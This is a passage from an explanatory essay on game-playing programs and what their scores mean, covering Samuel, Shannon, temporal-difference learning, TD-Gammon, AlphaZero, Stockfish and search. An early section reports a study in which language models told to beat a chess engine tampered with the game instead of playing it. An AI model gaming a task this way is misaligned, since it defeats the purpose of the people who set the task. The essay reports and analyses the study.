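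Wiener argued that Samuel had not foreseen all of the program's new habits, because otherwise he would have beaten it easily. This argument is weak, because Samuel could have known every weight and still lost to a program that calculated much faster than he could. Burck reports that Samuel gave much the same explanation, saying that the program won through memory, accuracy and speed. The changes in the weights are better evidence for Wiener's claim, since Samuel did not know in advance which features would reach the top of the list or which would change sign.

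Samuel also liked to say that people must be smarter than a machine to make it appear smarter than they are, which he quoted in 1983 as a paradox from his 1962 article. This is true if "smarter" means understanding how to build a machine that learns, but not if it means already knowing what the machine will learn.

### Is a derived aim still the maker's?

The machine's aim is in one sense its maker's, because the maker is responsible for it. Samuel's account explains this well, and it prevents a manufacturer from blaming the machine. But an aim can follow from somebody's instructions without being what that person wants. If the bottle factory's only aim is maximum production, then ordering more glass and adding a night shift follow correctly as subsidiary aims, even after the warehouse is full and the owner wants neither.

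Samuel's own experiments contain smaller examples. Two features returned to the top of his list with their signs reversed. The program had followed his rules both times, but at most one of each feature's two signs could have been what he wanted for any given kind of position. In another case, a programming error left Alpha with an outdated opponent. The machine followed its instructions, but the result was not what Samuel intended.

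Samuel's claim about where a machine's aims come from can therefore be completely true while Wiener's danger remains, because those aims may be the wrong ones. When Samuel described computers as "obedient servants," he meant that they would learn if somebody told them to and told them how. A machine that is obedient in this sense will carry out a bad instruction just as it would a good one.

In a more recent chess experiment, the systems could do more than choose legal moves. Bondarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, told language models to win against a strong chess engine and recorded whether they tampered with the game instead of playing it. Reasoning models, which AI companies train to work through a problem before answering, often tampered without any suggestion that they should. Other models, such as GPT-4o, tampered only after the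 researchers told them normal play would not work.

The second result is much weaker evidence of a mismatch between instruction and purpose, because telling a model that normal play won't work practically invites it to try something else. The set-up also mattered, since the opponent was very hard to beat honestly and the models could affect the game by means other than chess moves. The experiment shows that "win" can leave out a condition that most people would take for granted, as the father's wish did in *The Monkey's Paw*, but it does not show how often such systems would cheat in ordinary use.

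Samuel's account of derived intentions is also harder to apply to this case. He wrote his program's learning rule and could work out by hand what a single update would do. The developers of a language model also choose its training procedure, but no one could work out from that procedure in advance that the model will tamper with a chess game. The developers are still responsible for what the model does, but saying that the intention was theirs tells us very little about how it will behave.

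### Can anyone step in before it does harm?

A person can be too slow to check a machine's choices whether or not the machine has a will. At ten seconds each, checking the 4,000 positions that Samuel's program could score for one move would take a person about eleven hours. This delay is harmless in checkers, because the person can stop playing or lose the game. If the machine is launching missiles, even a complete and correct explanation is useless eleven hours later.

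According to Burck, Samuel expected people's control over machines to grow with their understanding of them. Wiener could accept this and still object that people must understand a machine in time to control it. A designer may fully understand how a machine learns without knowing what it has recently learned.

The bottle factory is not a very good example of this problem, because bottles pile up slowly. If somebody counted the stock once a month, the owner could stop production long before he went bankrupt. He lacks information about sales, and acting faster would not help him without it. Wiener explained the problem more clearly in 1964. People usually get what they want by comparing their progress with what they expected and changing course when necessary. If a machine makes all these comparisons itself and nobody can inspect it until it has finished, a mistake in the original aim can go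 uncorrected until then. He said that he would hate to ride in the first trial of an automatically steered car unless it had a handle that let him take over.

A practical answer on Samuel's side is to write the missing condition into the instructions. The factory could stop whenever it had 100,000 unsold bottles, and the war game's score could include national survival. Wiener agreed that such precautions are useful against dangers people already understand, but objected that they do little against dangers nobody has recognized. A limit on unsold bottles would prevent this bankruptcy, but it would not help if the machine increased production by making the glass too thin and customers discovered this only after filling the bottles.

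## Is the score a goal or a forecast of the result?

Wiener's war machine did harm because its points were its only goal. A chess program also plays for the highest score. That score may be its goal, so that +3 is a better position to reach than +2, or winning may be the goal and the score a forecast of who will win. The program plays the same move on either reading. A program that reaches +3 and then loses has still succeeded if the score was its goal. If the score was a forecast, the loss is some evidence that the forecast was too high.

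### Shannon's formula mixes the two

Most of Shannon's formula is a forecast. Players with an extra rook usually win, though having one does not end the game. In his appendix, Shannon wrote that the score should cover effects likely to last longer than the lines of play the program works out. That advice only makes sense if the score predicts what happens after the search stops.

The 200 points for the king are different, because checkmate is the object of the game. Adding them to the forecast can make the program delay checkmate to capture material. Suppose White is a queen down and can give checkmate at once, for a score of 200 − 9 = 191. If White can instead capture Black's queen and still force checkmate within the search, that line scores 200, so the program takes the queen first. Both lines win the game, but the formula still includes material, which is only evidence for a win, after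 the win is certain.

A checkers player who cannot move loses. Since this can happen only once in a game, Samuel's program tested for it separately instead of adding it into the score. Samuel explained the rest of the score as a series of substitutes for the result. A program that could look far enough ahead would only need to check whether it was still in the game. Since it can't, it looks for a lead in pieces, and if neither side has gained a piece within the moves it can examine, it looks for a better position. On this account, the score is a forecast of the result. But Samuel also fixed the weight of the piece advantage by hand and trained the other features to anticipate that advantage, so during learning the piece advantage partly served as the goal, although it was only evidence of who would win.

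Shannon noted that a programmer can change the machine's style by changing its weights, for example by putting high values on positional weaknesses. If the score is the goal, two machines with different weights have different goals, and neither is mistaken. If the score is a forecast, different weights give different forecasts of which positions win, and enough games could show which forecasts are more accurate.

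### Order and spacing

Minimax compares scores but never adds or averages them, so its choice stays the same after any change that keeps them in order. A program that averages over chance events, such as dice rolls, needs the right spacing between scores as well as the right order.

Suppose one move leads to a position scored 3, and another leads to a position scored either 1 or 4.

| | First move | Second move | Average of second | Lowest of second |
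|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 3 | 1 or 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Cubed scores | 27 | 1 or 64 | 32.5 | 1 |

Suppose one move leads to a position scored 3, and a second move leads to a position scored either 1 or 4. If a coin toss decides between 1 and 4, a program that averages scores plays the first move, because 3 is more than 2.5. Cubing every score keeps the positions in the same order, but the program then plays the second move, because 32.5 is more than 27. If the opponent decides, the second move is worth 1 with either set of scores, so minimax plays the first move both times.

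This freedom applies only to the finished score. In Shannon's sum, two rooks count 10 and a queen counts 9. Cubing each piece's value before adding would give two rooks 250 and a queen 729, which reverses the order. So the relative weights in the sum matter even under minimax.

The distances between the numbers matter in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory because it covers choices between gambles. Their utility function gives every outcome a number such that a person prefers the option with the highest average, and the person's choices between gambles determine the numbers. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, a draw is worth 0.7 to a player who is indifferent between a certain draw and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of winning and a 30 percent chance of losing. A player who needs only a draw to take first prize might value it at 0.95. Multiplying all the numbers by the same positive amount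 or adding a constant to all of them changes no choice, but cubing them can.

Shannon's exact values put a draw at 0, halfway between a loss (−1) and a win (+1). Minimax would choose the same moves if a draw were given any other number between −1 and +1.

The gaps between values in a utility function depend on a person's preferences, whereas the gaps in a forecast depend on how often positions are won. Probabilities of winning can safely be averaged. If a coin toss leads to either a position that wins 20 percent of the time or one that wins 80 percent, the chance of winning before the toss is 50 percent. Averaging scores in pawns is not always safe. If leads of 1, 3 and 4 pawns win 60, 95 and 98 percent of games, a certain lead of 3 is much better than an even chance of 1 or 4, which wins 79 percent.

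Samuel's work used both the ranking of scores and the spacing between them. His measure C depends only on how the program ranks the moves, so cubing the final scores would not change it. Delta is the difference between two scores, so it depends on their spacing.

### What exactly does a score estimate?

If a score is a forecast, we should be able to say what it forecasts. Abramson and Korf (1987) complained in *A Model of Two-Player Evaluation Functions* that the literature was vague about this. Textbooks called the score an estimate of a position's worth, merit, strength, quality or promise. The score has a clear meaning in one-person puzzles, where it estimates the length of the shortest solution.

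One popular answer was that a game score estimates the exact value of the position, but nobody can check such an estimate without searching to the end of the game. Another was to judge a score by how well a program plays with it. This tests the whole program, including its search, and shows only which of two scores is better, not how good either is.

In 1986, Jens Christensen and Richard Korf proposed two conditions for a good score. It should match the true result once the game is over, and it should stay the same along the best line of play. A program can check the second condition mid-game by comparing a position's score with the scores after later moves, much as Samuel's program did. Christensen and Korf used this idea to have a program learn the relative weights of the chess pieces.

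The first condition rules out a constant score such as the number of squares on the board, which Samuel gave as an example of a useless score. A score that met both conditions in every position would have to be the exact value, because the true results at the end of the game would determine the scores one ply earlier, and so on back to the start. A rough score can only come close to meeting both.

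In *Expected-outcome*, Abramson (1990) instead proposed that the proper score of a position is its average result if both players choose their moves at random from then on. This definition is precise, and a program can estimate the score in any game by playing random games to the end, though it sounds like a strange standard for good play.

It works well in the game of taking one or two sticks:

| Sticks left | Machine takes | Result against best play | Machine's chance of winning under random play |
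|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | win | 75 percent |
| 4 | 2 | loss | 50 percent |
| 3 | 1 | loss | 50 percent |
| 3 | 2 | loss | 0 percent |

With four sticks, the winning move has the highest random-play score. With three, the highest score goes to the move that gives the opponent a chance to go wrong. Minimax on exact scores does not favor that move.

The score depends on what "random" means. *The Expected-Outcome Model of Two-Player Games* (1987) describes the score as the chance that a randomly chosen end position is a win. Abramson and Korf instead weight each end position by the chance that random moves reach it. Suppose a player has two moves. One wins at once, and the other allows three replies, each of which ends the game in a loss for the player. Only one of the four end positions is a win, so the first definition gives a score of 1/4. Random play reaches that win half the time, so the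 second gives 1/2.

Abramson and Korf first tested the idea on games small enough to search completely. In tic-tac-toe, a player guided by the exact random-play score made about a sixth as many errors as one using a standard scoring rule. In a small version of Othello, a game in which players capture discs by surrounding them in a line, it made about a third as many. For full-size Othello, they estimated each score by sampling between 16 and 1,024 random endings. The player using these estimates won 48 games to 2 against one using a standard rule that weighted squares differently. Neither player looked ahead, but the sampling player often took as long as an hour over a move, while its opponent never took more than two seconds.

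To make the method faster, they used statistical regression to fit the weights of the standard rule's features to the sampled scores. With the learned weights, the program played about as well as it did with the expert's, although the learning procedure used only Othello's rules and the way to score a finished game. It lost badly with random weights for the same features, so the features alone do not explain the result.

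These experiments show that random play can give a useful forecast, but the standard Othello rule was not a strong opponent. The method also has a weakness in games such as chess. If White leaves a queen where only one of Black's 30 replies captures it, the queen survives 29 random replies out of 30, but a competent opponent takes it.

Abramson and Korf also learned weights that forecast the average margin in discs instead of the average result. The program that used these weights was somewhat stronger than the ones that forecast the result, even though a player wins Othello by having more discs at the end, and a margin of one is as good as a margin of 40. A margin contains more information about each game than a win or a loss does, so the best quantity to forecast need not be the goal itself.

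### Learning from the next forecast

Samuel's delta compares two guesses, either of which may be wrong. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, turned this kind of comparison into a general method and called Samuel's program its earliest and best-known use. In his introductory example, a weather forecaster predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday, giving a 50 percent chance on Monday and 75 percent on Tuesday. A conventional learning method waits until Saturday to compare both forecasts with the weather. On Tuesday, temporal-difference learning already raises the forecast for days like Monday, because the newer forecast is higher.

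Sutton wanted to study methods of prediction separately from goals. Earlier programs had used these methods to predict rewards or the results of checkers games, but they can be used to predict anything, such as rain, whether or not the forecaster wants it to happen.

In plain symbols, the rule for changing the weights is

change in w = α (Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) (∇Pₜ + λ∇Pₜ₋₁ + λ²∇Pₜ₋₂ + …)

Here w is the list of weights, Pₜ is the forecast at time *t*, and α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. ∇Pₜ lists how quickly the forecast changes as each weight changes. If the forecast is a weighted sum, these rates are the feature values. The number λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the correction also applies to earlier forecasts. If λ is 0, the program corrects only the latest forecast.

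Suppose a program forecasts the result of a game from two features, a lead in pieces and a lead in mobility. Their weights are 0.10 and 0.20. The machine leads by 2 in pieces and 1 in mobility, so the forecast is 0.10 × 2 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.40. After the next move, the forecast is 0.60. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0:

- The forecast rose by 0.20, and 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02.
- The weight for pieces rises by 0.02 × 2 = 0.04, to 0.14.
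- The weight for mobility rises by 0.02 × 1 = 0.02, to 0.22.
- The first position would now receive 0.14 × 2 + 0.22 × 1 = 0.50, halfway between the two original forecasts.

At the end of the game, the program compares its last forecast with the actual result instead of with another forecast. If the machine had won immediately after the first position, the program would have compared 0.40 with 1 instead of with 0.60. The last forecast moves toward the result, and the one before it moves toward the last forecast, so over many games the results come to affect even the forecasts for opening positions. Samuel's program did not tie its scores to the final result in this way, and relied on the fixed piece advantage instead.

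The changes from each forecast to the next, and finally to the result, add up to the error of the first forecast. If the forecasts in a game are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, and the machine then wins, which counts as 1, the changes are +0.1, −0.2 and +0.6. Their sum is +0.5, the difference between the result and the first forecast. Sutton proved that when λ is 1 and the forecast is a weighted sum, the method makes the same total change to the weights over a game as a standard method that compares every forecast with the result. It needs less memory because it doesn't have to store every forecast until the game ends.

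With a smaller λ, the two methods learn different things. Sutton imagines a type of position that, over many games, has led to a loss 90 percent of the time. A new position then leads to it, and the player happens to win. A method that uses only the result learns that the new position is good, because its only game ended in a win. Temporal-difference learning compares the new position with the familiar one it led to and learns that the new one is probably bad, since one lucky win should not outweigh all the earlier games.

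The argument depends on the later forecast being reliable and the later positions really being alike. If the program gives the same forecast to a group of different positions, the new position might lead only to the better ones in the group. The result of the game would then contain information that the next forecast leaves out. Learning from forecasts is faster when they are fairly good, but it can spread their errors when they are not.

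### TD-Gammon and the difference between reward and value

The method's most famous early success was in backgammon. Players roll dice and race their checkers around a board, and an exposed checker can be hit and sent back. There are 21 possible rolls, with about 20 legal moves for each, so the tree grows by a factor of several hundred at every ply. This made deep search impractical, so the quality of the forecast mattered a great deal.

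*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a program that learned its forecasts by playing against itself. It used a neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums and can represent combinations of features that a single sum cannot. The network had four outputs, for an ordinary win or a gammon by either side. A gammon, which counts double, is a win in which the loser has not taken any checkers off the board. The program scored every legal move and played the one with the highest expected outcome. It applied Sutton's rule after each ply and used the actual result at the end of the game.

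The weights were random at first, and early games lasted hundreds or even thousands of plies, compared with 50 or 60 in normal human play. In the first experiments, the network's only input was the number of checkers at each location. The best of these networks played 200,000 games against itself and became about as strong as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games using features he had designed. Some of the network's internal weights had formed patterns that resembled useful features. Samuel had never gotten his checkers program to form features of its own.

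When Tesauro added Neurogammon's features to the network's input, it became much stronger. He tested successive versions against some of the world's best players:

| Version | Opponents | Games | Net points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Robertie, Magriel and Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 | leading players at the 1992 World Cup | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

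The samples are small for a game with so much luck, and the later versions also searched two plies. But Bill Robertie, a former world champion, judged that version 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best human players. He also thought it had found new strategies that improved on normal expert play. A program that only imitated experts would have been less likely to find them.

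Reward is the number that defines success, which in TD-Gammon is the points at the end of a game. Value is the forecast of that reward. Suppose one move gives a 60 percent chance of an ordinary win and a 40 percent chance of an ordinary loss. Its value is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 points. Another gives a 35 percent chance of an ordinary win, a 20 percent chance of a gammon, which counts double, and a 45 percent chance of an ordinary loss. Its value is 0.35 + 2 × 0.20 − 0.45 = 0.30 points. The program plays the second move, although that move wins less often.

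Valuing a gammon above an ordinary win is correct if the aim is to collect points over many games, but wrong for a player who needs only one more point to win a match, since either result then wins it. Even if every probability in the example were perfect, the program would still play the wrong move, because the reward does not fit the situation.

Backgammon also has decisions that require more than ranking positions correctly. A player may offer to double the stakes, and the opponent must either accept or lose the current stake. If we ignore gammons and later doubles, an opponent who refuses loses 1 point. An opponent who accepts and has probability *p* of winning gets 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) points on average, so accepting is better if *p* is above 25 percent. Because the choice depends on the probability of winning, Tesauro fed the program's forecasts into a doubling formula from the 1970s.

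### Scores as winning chances: AlphaZero and Stockfish

AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Science* in 2018, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its neural network gives each position a value that estimates the average result, counting a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Training reduces the squared difference between this value and the result of the game. If a kind of position leads to seven wins and three losses, the average squared error is smallest when the value equals the average result, (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4.

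AlphaZero learns its values from the final results of games, whereas TD-Gammon learned from its own forecast at the next position. AlphaZero's search averages the values of the positions it examines, so its choice of move depends on how far apart wins, draws and losses are scored. A win is 1, a loss is −1, and a draw is 0, exactly halfway between them. A value of 0.2 can therefore mean 60 percent wins and 40 percent losses, or 20 percent wins and 80 percent draws. The program treats these as equal, but a player who must win the last game of a tournament would prefer the first.

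Stockfish, a free chess program that is among the strongest in the world, still reports its scores in pawns, but the unit has changed its meaning. In version 15.1, released in December 2022, the developers rescaled the score so that +1.00 stands for a 50 percent chance of winning against an equally strong copy of Stockfish, under the conditions of their standard tests. Later versions made the scale depend on the pieces left on the board. The developers fit the chance of winning to a curve of this form:

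chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^((*a* − *s*)/*b*))

Here *s* is the program's internal score, *a* is the score at which it wins half its games, and *b* determines how steeply the curve rises. Dividing *s* by *a* gives the score displayed to users. If *b* is a fifth of *a*, a displayed score of 0 means a 0.7 percent chance of winning, +0.5 means 7.6 percent, +1 means 50 percent and +2 means 99.3 percent. At the lower scores, most of the remaining games are draws. Going from +1 to +2 adds 49 percentage points to the chance of winning, while going from +2 to +3 adds less than one.

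The rescaling made the score easier to interpret but did not change Stockfish's moves, as expected of a program that chooses by comparing scores. The new number also does not apply to every player, because the chance of winning depends on who plays the rest of the game. In Slater's sample of master games, White averaged +0.27 when a pawn ahead at the 20th move. Stockfish's +1.00 stands for about half wins and half draws, an average of roughly +0.5. The two figures measure different things, because Stockfish's +1.00 no longer means an extra pawn and the masters made more mistakes.

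### Strong chess from forecasts alone

In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well a program could play chess without searching. Their paper, *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, describes a neural network with 270 million weights. They used Stockfish 16 to score every legal move in the positions from 10 million human games, which produced about 15 billion examples. They then converted the scores into winning chances and trained the network to predict them. The program forecasts the winning chance of each legal move and plays the move with the highest.

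The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only about 2300 against other programs there. A good enough forecast can therefore support very strong chess without any lookahead during the game. Training still relied on search, because Stockfish had searched each position to produce the examples, and the network learned to predict the results.

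The program also had trouble finishing games it had nearly won. When several moves all had a winning chance close to 100 percent, it might play one and then switch plans on the next move. It could keep switching until the game was a draw or it made a mistake. Samuel had solved the same problem by making quicker wins score higher. Ruoss and colleagues had the program check with Stockfish when it estimated a winning chance above 99 percent for each of its top five moves.

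If the score is a forecast, this failure is easy to explain. Each forecast may have been accurate for Stockfish, which would win from any of those positions, but it was too high for a program that might never carry out the winning plan.

### Wrong forecasts and badly chosen goals

People can check a forecast against events. If a program gives many positions a 70 percent chance of winning but wins only half of them, its forecast is wrong. Results cannot settle in this way whether a gammon should count double or a draw should count half as much as a win. Those are choices about the goal, and a goal can be wrong only in the sense that pursuing it does not serve the people who chose it. A program playing Wiener's war game could have predicted its points perfectly even if the game's rules for victory were wrong.

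A program that always plays the move with the highest forecast tends to pick moves whose forecasts are too high. Suppose two moves each have a true winning chance of 50 percent, but each forecast is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low, independently of the other. The higher forecast is 60 percent three times out of four and 40 percent otherwise, so it averages 55 percent. The chosen move's forecast is therefore 5 points too high on average, although neither forecast is biased on its own. With 30 moves to choose from, at least one forecast will almost certainly be too high. Turing gave a similar warning when he objected to maximizing mobility.

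Self-play can correct some errors in a program's forecasts. A program that overrates a kind of position will choose moves that lead to it, lose more often than it forecast, and lower the forecast. Self-play doesn't correct a bad goal, because the program judges every result by that goal.

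## Does searching further make up for a rough score?

Self-play can correct a program's forecasts before a game begins, and looking further ahead during the game can make the program less dependent on them. Samuel treated the score as a substitute for searching to the end of the game, which suggests that the quality of the score matters less the further a program looks ahead.

Shannon's formula rated the endgame with the weak back row as practically level, but a single ply of search found checkmate, which supports the claim. The claim is certainly true when the search reaches the end of the game. The dispute is about searches that stop well short of that point, where nearly every line still ends in a rough score.

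### Alpha-beta pruning

Alpha-beta pruning makes it much cheaper to look further ahead, without changing the score or the move that minimax finds. Suppose the machine has three moves and the opponent has three replies to each. The program examines the moves and replies in the order shown:

| Machine's move | Scores after the replies | Lowest | Scores the program needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 6, 5 | 4 | 4, 6, 5 |
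| B | 2, 8, 9 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 7, 3, 6 | 3 | 7, 3 |

Examining A shows that it guarantees at least 4. The opponent's first reply to B scores 2, so B is worth at most 2. The program skips the other two replies because they cannot make B better than A. It abandons C as soon as it finds the reply that scores 3. It has scored six positions instead of nine and still plays A.

The 4 in this example is alpha, the score that the machine can already guarantee. Beta is the score to which the opponent can already hold the machine. In a three-ply tree in Marsland's article, for instance, the opponent has one reply that holds the machine to 5. When the program examines another reply, it finds that the machine could answer with a move worth 6. The opponent will therefore avoid that reply, so the program doesn't need to look at the machine's other answers to it.

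The saving depends on the order of the moves. If the program in the table examined B first, then C, then A, it would have to score all nine positions. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved in 1975 that if the program always examines the best move first, the number of end positions it needs in a tree with *W* moves at each of *D* plies is

W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

The brackets round *D*/2 up in the first term and down in the second. With 30 moves and six plies, this gives 27,000 + 27,000 − 1 = 53,999 end positions, instead of 729 million.

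The formula has two terms because the program has to prove two things. To show that the machine can get at least a certain score, the program follows one good move for the machine at each turn and every reply by the opponent, which leads to 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 positions. To show that the machine cannot get more, the program follows every move by the machine and one good reply to each, which leads to another 27,000. The formula subtracts 1 because one position is in both sets.

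In the best case, a program can therefore look about twice as far ahead with the same work. In 1956 John McCarthy, who later named the method, recommended it to Alex Bernstein for IBM's chess program, but Bernstein was not convinced. With ideal ordering, the method would have cut the number of end positions the program had to score from 2,401 to 97.

Samuel calculated how much pruning helps in checkers. With eight moves available at each turn and ideal ordering, his program could look ten plies ahead by scoring about 66,000 positions in roughly five minutes. Without pruning, the same search would have taken more than 1,000 hours. In practice, forced jumps reduced the average number of available moves to about six. Pruning without ordering the moves had the same effect as reducing this to four, and his best ordering reduced it to 2.6, close to the ideal of √6, or about 2.4.

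A program can make a good guess at the best move in advance. Samuel's program ran a short preliminary search and sorted the moves by the results. Later chess programs searched one ply, then two, then three, and used each search to order the moves for the next. According to Marsland, early experimenters were surprised that this often took less time than searching directly to the final depth.

Chess programs also stored positions they had already searched, much as Samuel's rote learning did, so they could reuse the result when another order of moves led to the same position. This was especially useful in endings. In one position with locked pawns, Cray Blitz found the right king move in an 18-ply search. It found the complete best line at 33 plies, after examining four million positions in about 65 seconds.

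### What extra depth gained in chess

Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle with Joe Condon, measured how much searching deeper helped in the early 1980s by playing copies of Belle against each other, set to search different numbers of plies. An extra ply added roughly 200 rating points on average. A player with a 200-point advantage should score about 76 percent, counting a draw as half a win. Later experiments with other programs found that the gain shrinks as the search gets deeper.

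These matches isolate the effect of depth because both sides used the same score. They may exaggerate that effect, since a copy that searches one ply further examines everything its opponent examines and a little more, which is not true against a different kind of player. They also do not show that the quality of the score matters less at greater depth. To test that, we would have to check whether the difference in strength between a good score and a poor one shrinks as depth increases.

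Tournaments offered a rougher comparison, because programs with less chess knowledge could often search further. Marsland explains that filters like Bernstein's, which many programmers gave up in the 1970s, could not reliably detect a sacrifice whose benefit appeared several moves later. The developers of Cray Blitz at first discarded some moves at every position, but found that the time saved was often not worth the risk. A faster computer let them examine every move and still keep much of the program's computationally demanding chess knowledge.

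At the 1980 world computer championship, Belle tied with Chaos, one of the few remaining programs that searched selectively, and then won the playoff convincingly. Marsland called this perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for an apparent lack of knowledge. That is a lot to conclude from one playoff between programs that differed in many ways, although the conclusion fits the general success of programs that examined every move.

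Selective search had some successes. David Wilkins's program Paradise used detailed chess knowledge to form plans and checked them in a very small search tree. On a standard set of positions with material to win, it found the best continuation more often than two programs that searched far more positions. It took nine times as long, partly because it was written in a slow programming language. Paradise shows that knowledge can replace a great deal of search in tactical positions, but it was not playing full games under tournament time limits.

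The most famous success of deep search came in May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, by 3½ points to 2½. Deep Blue had 480 special chess chips and examined between 100 million and 200 million positions a second, at least 100 times the rate Shannon had considered very optimistic. It typically searched every line about 12 plies deep and followed forcing lines much further.

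But Deep Blue's score was complex. Its evaluation function recognized about 8,000 features, and its designers created most of them and set most of their weights by hand. After Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996, they made the machine faster for the rematch and redesigned its chip to recognize more features. We therefore can't tell from the match how much of the improvement came from speed. But the redesign suggests that the designers thought a better score was worth the effort, even though they already had the fastest chess machine in the world.

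Stockfish provides clearer evidence that the score matters even in a deep search. In 2020 its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. The program then examined fewer positions per second but became much stronger, because the better scores more than made up for the lost speed.

Search also needs a score that can distinguish one position from another, because finding two distant positions does not help a program choose between them if they receive the same score. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reports chess matches in which a program with search played one that used the same knowledge without search. One pair had learned its knowledge by reinforcement learning, but its score hardly changed between quiet middle-game moves. Adding search gained nothing, and every run finished at exactly 50 percent, largely because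 the players repeated moves. Another pair used scoring rules that took account of where the pieces stood and how safe the king was. The version with search scored 56.5 percent with a budget of 100 simulations, 57.2 percent with 200 and 62.2 percent with 400. These programs were weak and lost every game to stronger settings of Stockfish, so the exact gains may not apply to better players.

### Losses beyond the horizon

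Hans Berliner, who later led the team behind the chess program Hitech, described a more dangerous problem in 1973. A program that searches to a fixed depth may delay a loss until it falls beyond the last move it examines, and then treat the loss as avoided. He called this the horizon effect.

Marsland gives an example in which White's bishop attacks a black queen that cannot be saved. Black can block the attack with a pawn, which the bishop takes, and then do the same with three more pawns. After eight plies, Black has lost four pawns but still has the queen. In Shannon's points, this looks like a loss of 4 instead of 9, so the program plays the first pawn move. But the bishop is still attacking the queen, and Black eventually loses it too, for a total loss of 13 points.

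The search has made the program play worse than if it had accepted the loss of the queen. Searching two plies deeper would reveal the capture in this line, unless Black had another pawn to put in the way. Extra depth can therefore fix a particular case, but the same error can occur at the new depth limit. Continuing the search until the position is quiet also helps, although a program that checks only captures during this extension may count each pawn move as a successful defense. Marsland wrote in 1991 that all chess programs still had the problem to some extent.

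Some losses lie beyond the search horizon even when the program does nothing to delay them. In the final round of one North American computer championship, the program Nuchess had a good position against Cray Blitz and took a pawn with its rook. This led to a series of forced exchanges, after which Nuchess could not stop a black pawn that was still on its starting square. The pawn could not have become a queen until 13 plies after the rook's capture. Marsland was not sure exactly why Nuchess made the mistake, but he pointed out that people recognize the danger of such a pawn at a glance. Adding a term for unstoppable pawns to the scoring function would have taken much less computation than searching that far.

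In other positions, the search has no particular event to find. In a 1979 game between Duchess and Chaos, White had an advantage but no plan for using it. White moved the same bishop 21 times in a row while Black moved the king back and forth, and officials ended the game after more than ten hours. Marsland thought few programs would do better even in 1991, because winning required a long-term plan that search would not reveal.

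Samuel's checkers program had trouble with sacrifices for a similar reason. To save time, it discarded moves that looked poor in a short preliminary search. This search went two plies deep and continued through any jumps, which was enough to show the value of a sacrifice only if the player recovered the lost pieces immediately. If the player first had to make a quiet move or another sacrifice, the program might discard the best move before the main search began. Samuel tried several more complicated remedies, but they took too much computing time.

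### When deeper minimax chooses worse

The horizon effect comes from events the search doesn't reach. But around 1980, Dana Nau and Donald Beal independently found that in some simple model games, minimax makes more mistakes as it searches deeper, even though the score is just as accurate at every depth. Nau called such games pathological.

A small model shows how this can happen. Every position has two moves and is either won or lost for the player to move. At the bottom of the tree, each position has a 61.8 percent chance of being won, independently of the others. This percentage stays the same at every level, because a position is lost only if both moves lead to positions won for the opponent, and 0.618 × 0.618 = 0.382. The program's score labels each position won or lost, and each label has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong.

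Suppose the machine has one winning move and one losing move. If it scores the two resulting positions directly, it labels both correctly 81 percent of the time. Another 18 percent of the time, it gives both the same label and has to guess. Half of those guesses are right, so it finds the winning move in 90 percent of cases.

If the machine looks one ply further, the winning move looks good only if both of the opponent's replies do. Each has a 10 percent chance of looking like an escape, so the machine wrongly rejects the winning move's position 19 percent of the time. It mistakes the losing move for a winning one only about 7 percent of the time, but the average of these error rates has risen from 10 to 13 percent. The machine now finds the winning move in only 87 percent of cases, and the decline continues:

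| Plies searched | Chance of choosing the winning move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90 percent |
| 2 | 87 percent |
| 3 | 86 percent |
| 4 | 82 percent |
| 5 | 81 percent |

Minimax treats every label as if it were certainly correct. A deeper search gives it more labels, and a single wrong one can change the result, depending on where it is in the tree.

Chess programs improve with depth, so the model must differ from chess in some way. One difference is that the model's final results are independent of each other. In chess, a player who is a queen ahead usually stays well ahead after a reasonable move, so positions close together in the tree tend to have similar results. Nau compared a game in which he assigned the final results at random with one in which each result depended on the moves leading to it. Searching deeper led to worse moves in the random game but better moves in the other.

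In the model, every position is also equally hard to score, but in chess some are easier. If a line wins a queen, an error of half a pawn will not hide the advantage, and a program can recognize checkmate without error. A deeper search is more likely to find such lines, so it provides better information at the bottom of the tree as well as more of it.

Nim has much less of this similarity between neighboring positions. With piles of one, two and three, removing a single match from the largest pile turns a lost position into a won one. The result depends on whether the number of ones in each binary column is odd or even, and knowing all but one entry in a column gives no clue about that. *Impartial Games* (2022) tested a program that learned Nim in the same general way as AlphaZero. The program had more difficulty as the board grew, and in some positions it completely overlooked the best move.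 This is mainly a problem of learning a good score, rather than an example of Nau's result, but it shows that search may not make up for a flawed learned score in a game where positions that look alike have different results.

### Picking the highest score selects errors

Even in games where deeper search helps, a program still tends to pick moves it has overrated, and the exaggeration grows with the number of moves it compares. Suppose 30 moves are equally good, and the program's scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of half a pawn. This means that about two-thirds of the scores are within half a pawn of the truth. The highest of 30 such errors is, on average, 2.04 standard deviations above zero. The top-scoring move therefore looks about one pawn better than it is:

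0.5 × 2.04 = 1.02 pawns

The program loses nothing here, because all the moves are equally good. But if one move is really half a pawn better than the other 29, it gets the highest score only about 18 percent of the time. That is much better than the roughly 3 percent expected from choosing at random, but the program will still usually play a worse move that it has overrated.

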